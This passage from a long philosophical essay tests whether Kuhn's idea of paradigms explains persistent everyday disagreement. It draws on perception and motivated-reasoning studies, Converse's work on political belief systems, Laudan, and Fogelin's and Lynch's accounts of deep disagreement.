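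But Kuhn's historical cases mostly fit the weaker readings. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 and missed its motion. In 1781 William Herschel, using a much better telescope, noticed that it had a disc, which was odd for a star, and announced that it was a comet. Some months later Anders Lexell suggested that the orbit was a planet's. We can explain the 1769 observer's failure to notice the motion, and Lexell's reinterpretation of observations that others had already made, without supposing that the dot itself looked different to them.

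An example from Slate Star Codex shows that people can agree on an observation and still disagree about what it means. Samuel Rowbotham, who believed that the earth is flat, set up flags miles apart along a straight canal and found that he could see them all through a telescope. Alfred Russel Wallace accepted that the flags were visible, but said this was because air bends light.

Kuhn saw why history could not easily settle which reading is right. An astronomer who came to accept Copernicus said that he had once mistaken the moon for a planet, not that he used to see a planet and now saw a satellite. In a laboratory experiment with playing cards, by contrast, the experimenter knows what is really on each card.

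### Trick playing cards

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer each time, up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

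Students recognised normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards after 114. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still had not identified about a tenth of the trick cards at one second. All but one student at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, for instance calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. Sixteen became confused at some stage, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

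Kuhn thought this was a simple model of scientific discovery. People at first see only what they expect, then sense that something is wrong, and finally adjust their categories until the odd thing becomes expected.

The best evidence that the cards actually looked different comes from students who reported in-between colours, such as purple or brown. Half of them did this with the red spades and clubs, but only 15 per cent with the hearts and diamonds, although the experimenters had painted both the same red. But "purple" may have been a student's best guess about a card shown too briefly to see clearly. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and classes its outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung thought their findings did not fit the idea that people resist incongruities.

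Even if the original result is sound, it is a poor model of a lasting dispute. The students' mistakes usually disappeared within a second, and students needed 360 milliseconds to recognize their first trick card but only 84 once they had seen two or three. A longer look was enough to correct them, whereas the paradigm model is supposed to explain disagreements that persist after years of looking. A defender could point to the student who called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row, or to events such as a shove in a crowd, which nobody gets to see twice. But arguments about such events soon become arguments about memory.

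Whether beliefs alter perception at all is also in doubt. Psychologists have published many experiments that seem to show that they do, including one in which people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this research in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) and found none of it convincing. Some participants had probably guessed what the experimenter wanted. When researchers gave people an unrelated reason for wearing the backpack, the effect disappeared. Other experiments had measured people's judgement or memory instead of what they saw, or had merely led them to look at a different part of the scene. Firestone and Scholl also pointed out that visual illusions persist when we know better, as when two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal.

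Not everyone in the field accepts this. In *Expectation and attention increase the integration of top-down and bottom-up signals* (2019), people watched series of faces and houses that they could predict in one task but not in another. The researchers concluded that expectation and attention each affect how the brain combines incoming signals with its own, but through different pathways. However, expecting to see a house next is very different from having a political outlook.

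*Partisan Vision* reports a more political study, in which Americans counted the writing errors in a text after learning that either Democrats or Republicans had written it. Democrats found an average of 9.7 errors in the Democratic version and 9.9 in the Republican one. Republicans found 8.1 in the Republican version and 8.4 in the Democratic one. Both differences favour the reader's own party, but chance could easily have produced differences this small, and the same is true of a second sample. People seem to see much the same mistakes in a text whichever party they support.

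### Partisans watching the same film

Partisans disagree much more when they have to judge what other people are doing. On 23 November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. The two student newspapers gave such different accounts that a psychologist from each university decided to study the quarrel. Hastorf and Cantril, in *They Saw a Game* (1954), began by giving students a questionnaire a week after the game. Of 161 Princeton students, 93 per cent called the game rough and dirty, compared with 42 per cent of 163 Dartmouth students. At Princeton, 86 per cent thought that Dartmouth had started the rough play, while the most common answer at Dartmouth was that both teams had.

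Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they saw. On average, Dartmouth students counted 4.3 infractions by the Dartmouth team, and Princeton students counted 9.8. A Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film saw so few infractions that he thought part of it had been cut and telegraphed to ask for the missing part.

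Hastorf and Cantril's figures do not support their sweeping conclusion that there was no single game "out there" to observe and that each spectator experienced a different one. The two groups almost agreed about Princeton's infractions, counting 4.4 and 4.2. Marking an infraction also takes judgement, since a viewer has to decide whether a hard tackle broke the rules. The students had been hearing accusations for weeks before they saw the film, and some may have used the form to defend their side.

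Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, used procedures designed to prevent deliberate bias. Their participants still favoured the teams they supported, but seemed unaware of it and gave reasons that made their judgements look fair.

The football study is reasonable evidence that people can honestly report different events about the same game, but it is much weaker evidence for the paradigm model. The students came from similar backgrounds, and the two groups did not differ in how well they thought they knew the rules. They disagreed because they supported different teams, and supporting Dartmouth is not a foundational assumption about what counts as a foul.

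In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked people who differed in their basic values to act as jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up a demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, and the protesters denied it. Everyone watched the same video. Half believed it showed opponents of abortion outside a clinic, and the others believed it showed students outside a campus recruitment centre, protesting against the rule that kept openly gay people out of the American military.

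The researchers classified people by whether they preferred hierarchy or equality, and by whether they put the individual or the community first. The table gives the percentage in each group who thought the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical, community first | 39 | 74 |
| Hierarchical, individual first | 62 | 83 |
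| Egalitarian, community first | 56 | 35 |
| Egalitarian, individual first | 76 | 45 |

People with opposite outlooks disagreed about the same video of a protest, as the paradigm model predicts. But people with the same outlook also disagreed with each other when they had heard different accounts of what the protest was for. If an outlook fixed what someone counts as blocking a path, the protest's aim should not have mattered. People seem instead to have judged the protesters' behaviour by whether they liked that aim.

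Kuhn's model might still explain this result. People have beliefs about how student activists and opponents of abortion tend to behave, and they may use those beliefs to fill in what an unclear video leaves out. They would then be interpreting the video in light of background assumptions, much as Kuhn described. The experiment provides no way to distinguish this from simple favouritism.

### Two studies of the death penalty

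The best-known experiment on this subject presented the facts in print, which leaves less room than a film for doubt about what happened. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. They then read criticisms of each study and the researchers' replies, rated how well the researchers had done the work, and said how their own views had changed.

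Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. The table uses scales from −8 to 8. A positive number in the first row means that people judged the study that found deterrence to be the better one, and in the second row that they reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty.

| | 1979 supporters | 1979 opponents | Repeat: supporters | Repeat: opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
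| Difference in rated quality | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Reported change of view | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both times, each side preferred the study that agreed with it and said that reading both had made it more certain of its view. The preference is a solid finding, which Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also reported in four studies on two controversial subjects.

The second finding depends on asking people how much they have changed. Guess and Coppock report that when researchers instead measured opinions before and after, no replication found the two sides moving apart on average. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that some people do become more extreme, but not many. Guess and Coppock also point out that the 1979 experiment had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly gave people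 different mixtures, supporters and opponents both moved towards whichever side the evidence favoured.

Supporters and opponents on the whole gave higher ratings of quality to whichever study had reached their own conclusion. These ratings would support the paradigm model if the two sides had different ideas of good research, but the experiment's design counts against that. One invented study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and Lord's team varied which method went with which conclusion. Someone with a settled preference for one method would have favoured it whatever it showed.

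Lord's team suggested that people accept findings they agree with at face value and look hard for faults in those they don't. Kari Edwards and Edward Smith (1996) supported this by finding that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs. People who do this may share their opponents' standards but apply them unevenly. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that some biases of this kind are defensible. Under Bayes' rule, a surprising result can be a good reason to suspect the study.

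### Loyalty and trust

These experiments show that people on opposite sides interpret the same material differently, but not that rival systems of assumptions are the reason. Group loyalty could also explain the difference. People may assess information in a way that keeps them on good terms with their own side, which is an example of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, or reasoning that serves a goal other than accuracy. Another possible explanation is trust. Most people have never checked a clinical trial or a crime statistic, so they rely on others to tell them what is true. Two people with identical standards can disagree if one listens to a herbalist and the other to a doctor.

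The three explanations make different predictions about what should change people's minds.

| Change | Rival paradigms | Group loyalty | Different trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own party backs a policy that conflicts with their principles | They still oppose it | They support it | They support it if they rely on the party's judgement |
| Something unrelated makes them feel more secure about themselves | No effect | They resist evidence less | No effect |
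| Both sides can check a simple fact for themselves | They may still disagree | They disagree if their group has a stake in it | They agree |

In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) tested the first prediction. Liberal and conservative students read about a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. When the parties were not mentioned, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one, as their principles would suggest. When students learned which party supported the programme, they followed their own party almost regardless of what the programme offered. They also denied that the party had influenced them.

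Cohen found that students' views of a welfare policy depended on their party's position, which is hard to explain if people's assumptions alone decide what they think of a policy. The finding doesn't show whether the students followed their party out of loyalty or trust. A student who knows little about welfare might sensibly suppose that the party has looked into it and shares the student's aims. The party's position also changed what students believed about the policy's facts and moral meaning, so a loyal or trusting person may give reasons that sound like a difference in principle.

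*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) provides a better test of motive. The experimenters had some participants think about another source of self-worth before reading evidence against their view of the death penalty. These participants found the evidence more persuasive than the others did. Thinking well of oneself does not change one's standards of evidence or make a source more reliable, so neither the paradigm model nor differing trust predicts this result. The researchers concluded that a wish to protect one's identity was part of the explanation. But a person's identity can depend on a belief that no group requires, so this is only indirect evidence of group loyalty.

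*Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) notes that studies have found no consistent link between motivated reasoning and how closely an issue is tied to a person's sense of self, and that other motives may be involved.

The writing-error experiments are relevant to the last row of the table because readers could count the mistakes without relying on anyone, and party made almost no difference. Differing trust predicts this result, but loyalty can also explain it, since neither party has much at stake in a few spelling mistakes. A fairer test would use a fact that matters to both parties and that people could see for themselves.

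Differences in whom people trust also fit many disputes in which neither side has direct experience. Martin has felt his knee improve, but he knows about the generations of earlier patients only from herbalists. If his own herbalist told him that the remedy had failed most of them, and he gave it up, trust would explain his old opinion better than a rival system of medicine would. If he kept taking it because his knee had improved, the paradigm model would be more plausible, but so would the simpler explanation that he felt better and did not much care why.

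## Whether ordinary outlooks are paradigms

Kuhn first used the idea of a paradigm to explain why scientists agree. He spent the academic year 1958–59 at the Center for Advanced Studies in the Behavioral Sciences, mostly among social scientists, who often disagreed openly about which problems and methods were properly scientific. In his preface, Kuhn says he doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions. He concluded that natural scientists can get on with their work because they have all learned from the same model solutions.

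The paradigm model of disagreement uses Kuhn's idea to explain why people keep arguing, whereas Kuhn used it to explain why scientists agree. But arguments about private schools or a herbal remedy look more like the quarrels he saw among social scientists than like anything he saw among physicists, and he attributed those quarrels to the lack of a shared paradigm.

### Science before its first paradigm

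Kuhn thought most sciences had once been in a similar state. Before Newton, one school of optics held that light consists of particles given off by bodies, another that it is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that the eye sends something out. Each school concentrated on the phenomena its theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later. Writers on light had no common beliefs to build on, so each started again from the foundations and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain light.

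In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others gave the two equal importance. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction well but attraction and repulsion badly. Several of them therefore tried to bottle the fluid, and in the 1740s this led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory. The next generation adopted the theory, although it never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians then stopped restating their first principles and turned to more detailed experiments.

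The dispute about economic justice that MacIntyre describes resembles research on electricity before Franklin, since each side begins from its own foundations and stresses what its own theory handles best. Kuhn did not find such differences strange, but he was surprised that they largely disappear in the sciences. If ordinary outlooks are like his early schools, disputes about justice persist because nobody has produced a moral equivalent of Franklin's work on the Leyden jar, an achievement so useful that people in other schools want to build on it. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes the disagreement to the lack of such an achievement, whereas the paradigm model was supposed to attribute it to the paradigms people have.

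Kuhn changed his mind about whether the early schools had paradigms. In 1962 he usually wrote as if they had none, though his preface allows that "something much like a paradigm" guided each school. In the postscript he decided that they all had paradigms, and that a maturing science acquires a new kind, which identifies puzzles, gives clues to solving them and guarantees that a clever enough scientist will succeed. One reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* prefers to reserve "paradigm" for views that almost everyone in a field accepts, and to call competing views schools. By that definition, no political outlook in a democracy is a paradigm. Many could be paradigms by Kuhn's later definition, but most of what he says about puzzles, anomalies and crises applies only to the kind found in mature sciences.

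In the postscript, Kuhn also answers readers who enjoyed the book because they thought it applied to many other fields. He did not want to discourage them, but they puzzled him. His picture of long periods under one tradition, separated by sudden breaks, was bound to fit politics and the arts, because he had borrowed it from historians of those subjects. His main contribution was to apply it to science, which most people thought developed differently. He suspected that the idea of the exemplar was also new, and suggested that historians of art might understand style better if they saw paintings as modelled on one another rather than on abstract rules. But he complained that many readers had missed the other half of his argument, about how unusual science is. A sudden break in a country's politics, or in a friend's political views, is therefore little evidence of a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

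### What counts as a paradigm

In June 1961, the year before *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared, James Conant warned Kuhn that people might dismiss him as a man who had used the word "paradigm" as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Conant, the president of Harvard, had introduced Kuhn to the history of science. Kindi quotes his letter in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, along with later complaints, including Arnold Thackray's remark that the paradigm was "a brilliant wrong idea".

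The best-known complaint came from an admirer. Margaret Masterman, who worked in the computer sciences, indexed Kuhn's book while she was in hospital with hepatitis. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), Masterman listed twenty-one senses of the word, which Kuhn later remembered as twenty-two. A paradigm could be a myth, a textbook, a piece of apparatus, a set of political institutions or a pack of trick cards. She sorted the senses into three groups:

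- Metaphysical paradigms are sets of beliefs or ways of seeing.
- Sociological paradigms are achievements that a community accepts, and the habits of work that go with them.
- Construct paradigms are things people use to solve puzzles, such as an instrument, a textbook or an analogy.

Masterman complained that Kuhn's philosophical critics had noticed only the metaphysical senses of "paradigm". She thought the construct sense was basic, because scientists in a new field often have a device or trick that solves puzzles before they have a theory. Her complaint also applies to most versions of the paradigm model. Cotgrove's environmentalists and industrialists, and Alexander's Aristotelian and utilitarian, have different views of the world, but nobody has shown that they use different tools for solving puzzles. A defender can reply that Kuhn kept a broad sense of the word in 1969, although even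 that sense included the model solutions.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander raised a different worry, that paradigms outside Kuhn's examples from physical science are either very hard to identify or too easy. He tried to name the paradigms behind some recent scientific papers. One compared antidepressants, so its paradigm might be biological psychiatry. But a doctor a thousand years ago, who believed that health depends on four bodily fluids, could have compared different kinds of leeches in the same way. The paradigm might instead be the use of controlled trials, but that has nothing to do with depression. Alexander also asked whether looking both ways before crossing a street rests on a paradigm of motorised transport, with assumptions such as "buses exist".

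If paradigms are too easy to identify, premise 1 of the model is true but trivial. Everyone who crosses a road relies on assumptions, but that doesn't explain why people disagree. To make the premise informative, we have to say what would show that an outlook is not a paradigm.

### Five features of a mature science

We can test whether ordinary outlooks are paradigms by checking them for the features that Kuhn found in mature sciences, starting with a trained community. Scientists in one specialty have had similar educations and have read the same technical literature. Kuhn thought such communities often had only about a hundred members, whose audience was one another. The clergy come closest to this, and Kuhn thought scientific training was narrower than any other except perhaps that of orthodox theology. But he thought even the most abstract theologian cares more than a scientist does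 about what lay people think. Most believers learned their religion at home and at services. Few voters have had any political training, and people pick up their morals from family, friends and stories. Martin has only been a patient, although his herbalist may have studied for years.

Ordinary outlooks resemble paradigms more closely in their use of exemplars. Kuhn compared a paradigm to a judge's decision that later judges apply to new circumstances, and people use examples in a similar way in morals and politics. A Christian may decide how to treat a stranger by thinking of the Good Samaritan. A politician may oppose a concession to a dictator because it looks like the Munich agreement of 1938. Like Kuhn's physics student, they see a new case as resembling an old one, and may be unable to say exactly how. But a teacher can tell the student that an answer is wrong, and a student who keeps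 getting answers wrong will not become a physicist. No one has that authority over the politician, and a colleague can compare the same concession to a compromise that kept the peace.

Agreed puzzles are rarer outside science. Kuhn noted that scientists can choose problems they expect to solve, whereas engineers, many doctors and most theologians have to deal with problems because they are urgent. The same is true of voters and people caring for a sick parent. Some groups outside science do have puzzles in his sense. A theologian who works out the details of a doctrine, or a philosopher who refines Kant's ethics, makes progress in the eyes of everyone who shares their premises. But most religious and moral disputes are about the premises.

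An anomaly requires an expectation definite enough to fail, and people who accept that they have to explain the failure. Religious thinkers have long recognised suffering as an anomaly for belief in a good and all-powerful God. Moral philosophers see a difficulty for utilitarianism in cases where it seems to require something monstrous, such as killing one patient and using the organs to save five others. In politics, opponents seldom agree on what would count as failure. When a policy disappoints, its supporters can say that the government applied it half-heartedly or that things would have been worse without it. Chemists also made excuses for phlogiston, but they came to agree that the weight gained in burning needed an explanation.

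Scientific paradigms and ordinary outlooks differ most in whether consensus eventually forms. Kuhn says that rival schools are rare in science and that their competition usually ends quickly, whereas Christianity and Islam have coexisted for some fourteen centuries. Moral opinion does sometimes converge, and hardly anyone now defends slavery, but laws and wars helped bring that about as well as argument. Alexander wonders whether philosophy would become a science if the Aristotelians forced everyone else out of the universities. Kuhn's book suggests that it would not. He wrote that if authority alone decided between paradigms, especially authority from outside the profession, the result might be a revolution but not a scientific one. Scientists have an unwritten rule against appealing to heads of state or the general public, whereas politicians in a democracy have to appeal to the public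 and can win an election without persuading any of their opponents.

The paradigm model does not need all of these features. None of its five premises requires anomalies, and the model is meant to explain a lack of consensus. But it does need premise 2, which says that a person's assumptions cohere.

### Do people's political beliefs hang together?

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the American political scientist Converse tested something close to premise 2. He studied what he called constraint among beliefs. Constraint is static if we can predict a person's other opinions from one of them, and dynamic if a change in one would require the person to change others. Converse thought that constraint is less often logical than social, because people receive beliefs in packages and often learn which ones go together without learning why. The Shakers, an American religious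 sect, loved labour-saving devices and built an early washing machine, although visitors expected them to distrust machines because they lived plainly and apart from the world, as the Amish do.

In 1956, interviewers asked a national sample of Americans what they thought of the parties and presidential candidates. Converse later sorted the respondents by the kinds of reasons they gave.

| How people judged parties and candidates | Percentage of the sample |
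| --- | --- |
| Relied on an abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative | 2.5 |
| Mentioned such a scale, but relied on it little or perhaps misunderstood it | 9 |
| Asked how groups such as farmers or workers would fare | 42 |
| Thought of good or bad times, or of a single policy | 24 |
| Did not mention policy at all | 22.5 |

In 1960, interviewers asked the same people what made one party more conservative than the other. Thirty-seven per cent could not say what "conservative" meant, and only 17 per cent gave a broad explanation. Many of the rest thought it meant spending less money.

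People might have connected beliefs without being able to describe them, so Converse also compared opinions on particular issues. He used a measure of association on which 0 means that one opinion doesn't help predict another and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. On domestic issues, the average was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 but only 0.23 among the public. If two candidates differed on both housing and education, the one who was more liberal on housing would also be more liberal on education about three times in four. For two members of the public, the same prediction would be right about six times in ten, only slightly better than guessing. Between domestic and foreign issues, the averages were 0.25 for candidates and 0.11 for the public.

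A defender of premise 2 could reply that everyone has a system, but that ordinary people's systems are too individual to show up as a common pattern. Each person's answers should then at least be stable, but when people were asked the same question again about two years later, only about thirteen in twenty took the same side, compared with the ten expected by chance. On whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, the answers fitted a model in which some people never change their minds and everyone else answers at random. One man called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for the working man, but he firmly believed that private business should handle both housing and power.

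Later surveys found more constraint, and political scientists disputed the reason. Rapoport (1978) reports that George Bishop and three colleagues attributed the increase to changes in question wording. He also notes that the share of people who judged politics without any sign of an ideology was almost exactly the same in 1968 as in 1956. But more recent interviews suggest that the number of Americans with connected political beliefs has grown substantially since then, so the 1956 percentages are a poor guide to the present.

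Unstable answers might also mean that the questions were bad. Converse replied that people who had raised the issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions. He expected the same contrast between clergy and ordinary church members on religious questions, but did not test this.

His results damage premise 2 as a claim about everyone, but do less damage to the model's account of actual quarrels. A person who favours public housing one year and opposes it the next, for no particular reason, does not persistently disagree with anybody. People with steady opinions are more likely to be the ones who keep arguing.

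However, even stable, consistent opinions may not depend on one another. Coppock and Green (2022) found that the views of an elite sample were consistent with each other but lacked dynamic constraint. They suggest that political elites may be more likely to be criticized for expressing inconsistent positions. If so, party activists may keep their opinions consistent because their colleagues expect it. An activist who privately changed her mind about taxes would then have no need to rethink immigration, though she might find it hard to admit the change in public. Premise 2, by contrast, claims that the beliefs themselves make it hard to give up one and keep the rest.

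### Changing one part at a time

The American philosopher Larry Laudan made a similar point about scientists in *Science and Values* (1984). He divided what Kuhn had called a paradigm into theories about the world, methods for testing theories, and the aims of science. In Kuhn's original account, all three tend to change together in a revolution. Laudan thought scientists usually keep two of them while changing the third, and use the two they keep to judge the change.

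Suppose a group of scientists adopts a new theory because it does better when judged by their existing methods. The theory then gives them reason to think one of those methods is unreliable, so they replace it. Later they realise that no method could achieve one of their old aims, and they give up the aim. They had a good reason for each step at the time. A historian who looks only at the beginning and the end will find that the theory, the methods and the aims have all changed, and may conclude that the scientists leapt from one world to another.

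In one of Laudan's cases, many eighteenth-century scientists thought they should infer theories from observation and avoid guessing about things nobody could see. But theories that relied on invisible fluids and particles became too useful to ignore. Scientists eventually accepted guesses about hidden causes, as long as they could test the consequences. They had revised their methods because of their theories, which could not happen if each paradigm's methods simply supported the theories it already contained.

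Kuhn's postscript gives a similar example. After John Dalton proposed his atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, chemists adopted its rules about the weights in which substances combine but kept arguing, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed. They could do the same chemistry while disagreeing about what the world is made of. By the time of the postscript, Kuhn held that the parts of a paradigm should no longer be discussed "as though they were all of a piece".

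Laudan's argument suggests how some everyday disputes could end. Helen and Martin judge remedies by different methods, but they both want his knee to hurt less, so they can ask which method has been better at finding treatments that help. Helen could point out that doctors trusted bloodletting for centuries, although it harmed most of the patients. Martin can see that this counts against relying on tradition without accepting controlled trials. He might reply that trials have also misled doctors, and they would then be arguing about each method's record instead of restating their preferences.

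The dispute about private schools is harder because the aims conflict. Laudan thought people could still criticise an aim by showing that no one can achieve it, or that it does not fit what its supporters do and approve of elsewhere. A defender of private schools might say that abolishing them would not make access equal, since rich parents would hire tutors. An opponent might ask whether freedom of agreement would also permit a school to turn away children because of their race. Either argument could lead someone to modify a principle, but neither has to. A person who wants equal access, for example, may decide that partial success is better than none.

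John Nerst, another reader quoted by Slate Star Codex, objects more generally to treating outlooks as self-contained. He thinks they usually overlap, and that people can move parts of one into another without those parts losing all their meaning. The same page quotes the philosopher Steven Horst, who points out that Kuhn's own holism applied only within a theory. Kuhn's holism therefore gives no reason to expect that Martin's trust in herbalists depends on his religion or his politics.

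### A narrower version of the model

The best reply is to claim less, for example by restricting the model to people with training or strong commitments, who most resemble the members of Kuhn's communities. The herbalist and Helen's doctor have each learned from teachers and model cases, and each has colleagues who would object to a careless diagnosis. Converse found that candidates' opinions were more closely connected to one another than the public's, and that people with a particular interest in an issue had more stable opinions on it. Morgan's New Zealand survey had similar results.

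This version could still cover many of the disputes we hear about, because committed people do most of the arguing in public. Converse thought that those who comment publicly on politics were probably a fraction of one per cent of the population. Perhaps everyone else picks up the arguments of these few, and with them a simplified copy of the paradigm. But when Converse compared people's votes in 1956 with their social class, he found little sign that less informed voters followed better informed people of the same class, except that wives tended to vote as their husbands did. And if Martin is only repeating what his herbalist told him, he is relying on trust and needs no paradigm of his own.

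The other option is to keep only part of the analogy. Two people may get stuck in an argument simply because they have learned from different examples and differ over two or three relevant assumptions, even if they don't hold complete rival systems. Martin's beliefs about averages and long-used remedies support each other, and together they let him reject most objections Helen can raise to his remedy, even if he agrees with her about everything else.

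This is probably true of many disputes, but it gives up much of what made the comparison with Kuhn interesting. People knew long before 1962 that an argument can stall when the two sides start from different assumptions. A cluster of two or three beliefs is also easier to revise than a whole outlook, so the defender has to explain why Martin does not revise his after a year of talking to Helen. The explanation may be different in another family that argues about religion or money. Some philosophers similarly doubt that Fogelin's deep disagreements are all of one kind.

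## Deep disagreement and hinge commitments

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin arrived at something like premise 4 without relying on the history of science, by asking what two people must have in common before they can argue at all. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) describes a driver who explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion would rather go to the supermarket last, so that the ice cream does not melt. They may argue heatedly, but they can settle the matter because both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to stinking fish and frozen ice cream to melted. Neither mentions these beliefs and preferences, since neither doubts them.

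### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin's argument has roughly six steps:

1. People can argue in the normal way only if they share many beliefs and preferences, and also procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's record can look it up.
2. The words people use to judge arguments depend on this common ground. To call someone pig-headed is to say that they are ignoring reasons whose force they would recognise if they had less at stake.
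3. The less common ground people have, the less they can argue. They may go on using the language of argument, but it appeals to a shared background that does not exist.
4. Some disagreements come from a clash between framework propositions, the underlying principles that normally supply the common ground.
5. Bringing these principles into the open does not help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support one another.
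6. Argument therefore cannot resolve such a disagreement, and only persuasion is left.

Fogelin calls a disagreement of this kind deep. Both people in a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. An argument can be angry or never reach agreement without being deep, since one person may just be stubborn.

One of Fogelin's examples is abortion. The two sides can agree about when a foetus's heart starts beating and when the foetus could survive outside the womb. They can even agree that human life is sacred and still disagree about whether the foetus is a person, which the biological facts do not settle. Fogelin imagines an opponent of abortion explaining that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg at conception or very soon afterwards. This belief belongs to a religious tradition based on revelation and faith, so anyone who disputes it soon ends up disputing the tradition.

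His other example is racial quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair to individuals because some who benefit have never suffered from prejudice, and some who lose out have never gained from it. Supporters reply that white people as a group discriminated against black people as a group, so the first group owes the second redress. Both sides may accept all the history and statistics, but they still disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims.

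Step 3 is a claim about degree, but step 6 is absolute. People who clash over one framework proposition usually share much else, as Fogelin's own account of the abortion dispute shows. He also says that a person takes part in many ways of life, some of them barely related. Someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources, because the second coming is near, might still be an expert on short-term leases. To get from step 3 to step 6, Fogelin has to show that what the parties share is irrelevant to their dispute. Premise 4 of the paradigm model has the same gap. In a footnote on quotas, he says that in his experience everyone sees some force in the appeal to individual rights. If so, the two sides already share one principle and are arguing about whether to add another.

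Step 5 may also be unnecessary. In *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, Davson-Galle (1992) agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but thinks that such a disagreement may concern a single proposition rather than a whole system.

### Wittgenstein's hinges

Fogelin credited his thesis to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose last notebooks appeared in 1969 as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein wrote that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions that we do not doubt, as a door depends on its hinges. Philosophers now use the term "hinge commitments" for certainties that make it possible to give reasons but that people do not hold for reasons. Most of Wittgenstein's examples are mundane, such as that I have two hands, that I know my own name, and that I have never been to the moon.

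Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, explains why a hinge commitment is not an ordinary belief with very good evidence. In ordinary circumstances, seeing your hands gives you no further reason to believe you have them, because you are no more certain of your eyesight than of your hands. You did not choose the commitment and rarely put it into words, and it shows mainly in how you act. Even if a philosopher convinces you that you have no grounds for believing you have hands, you will still use them to pick up your coffee. But someone who wakes up in hospital after a serious car accident may well look to see whether they still have both hands, and then what they see is a good reason for believing it.

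The Wittgenstein passage that matters most to Fogelin is about people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Wittgenstein asks whether they are wrong, and whether calling them wrong would merely be using our own way of thinking to attack theirs. He says he would give them reasons, but wonders how far the reasons would go. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", he writes, and gives the example of missionaries converting natives.

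Wittgenstein doesn't say how soon reasons run out, and much of the passage consists of questions, so it is uncertain whether he held Fogelin's thesis. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden and William Brenner use cases drawn mainly from Wittgenstein to argue that reason sometimes helps resolve deep disagreements.

### Hinges or principles of evidence?

Later philosophers have proposed two main theories of what makes a disagreement deep. According to the first, a disagreement is deep when the parties have conflicting hinge commitments. Pritchard suggests that someone who grew up in a community where everyone took God's existence for granted may have a religious hinge that a person from a secular home lacks. People from very conservative and very left-wing surroundings may likewise have different political hinges.

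The American philosopher Michael Lynch proposed the second theory, on which the parties disagree about basic principles of evidence. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes the four conditions that Lynch set in 2010:

- Commonality: the parties share an epistemic goal, such as finding out the truth about something.
- Competition: their principles pick out different methods as the most reliable on that subject, and the methods can lead to incompatible beliefs.
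- Non-arbitration: there is no further principle, accepted by both, that would settle the matter.
- Mutual circularity: each can defend their principle only with an argument that already relies on it.

Lynch's example is a dispute about the age of the earth. One person relies on a holy book, and the other on fossils and radiometric dating, which estimates a rock's age from radioactive decay. The believer accepts that such techniques are often reliable, but gives the book priority on questions about the distant past. The believer can justify this only by appealing to the book or to religious experience, which the other person does not trust.

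Helen and Martin meet the first two conditions because they both want to know whether the remedy works and they trust different methods. But if both would accept a trial in which a herbalist picks the patients, they do not meet the third, and their disagreement is not deep by Lynch's definition, however long it has lasted.

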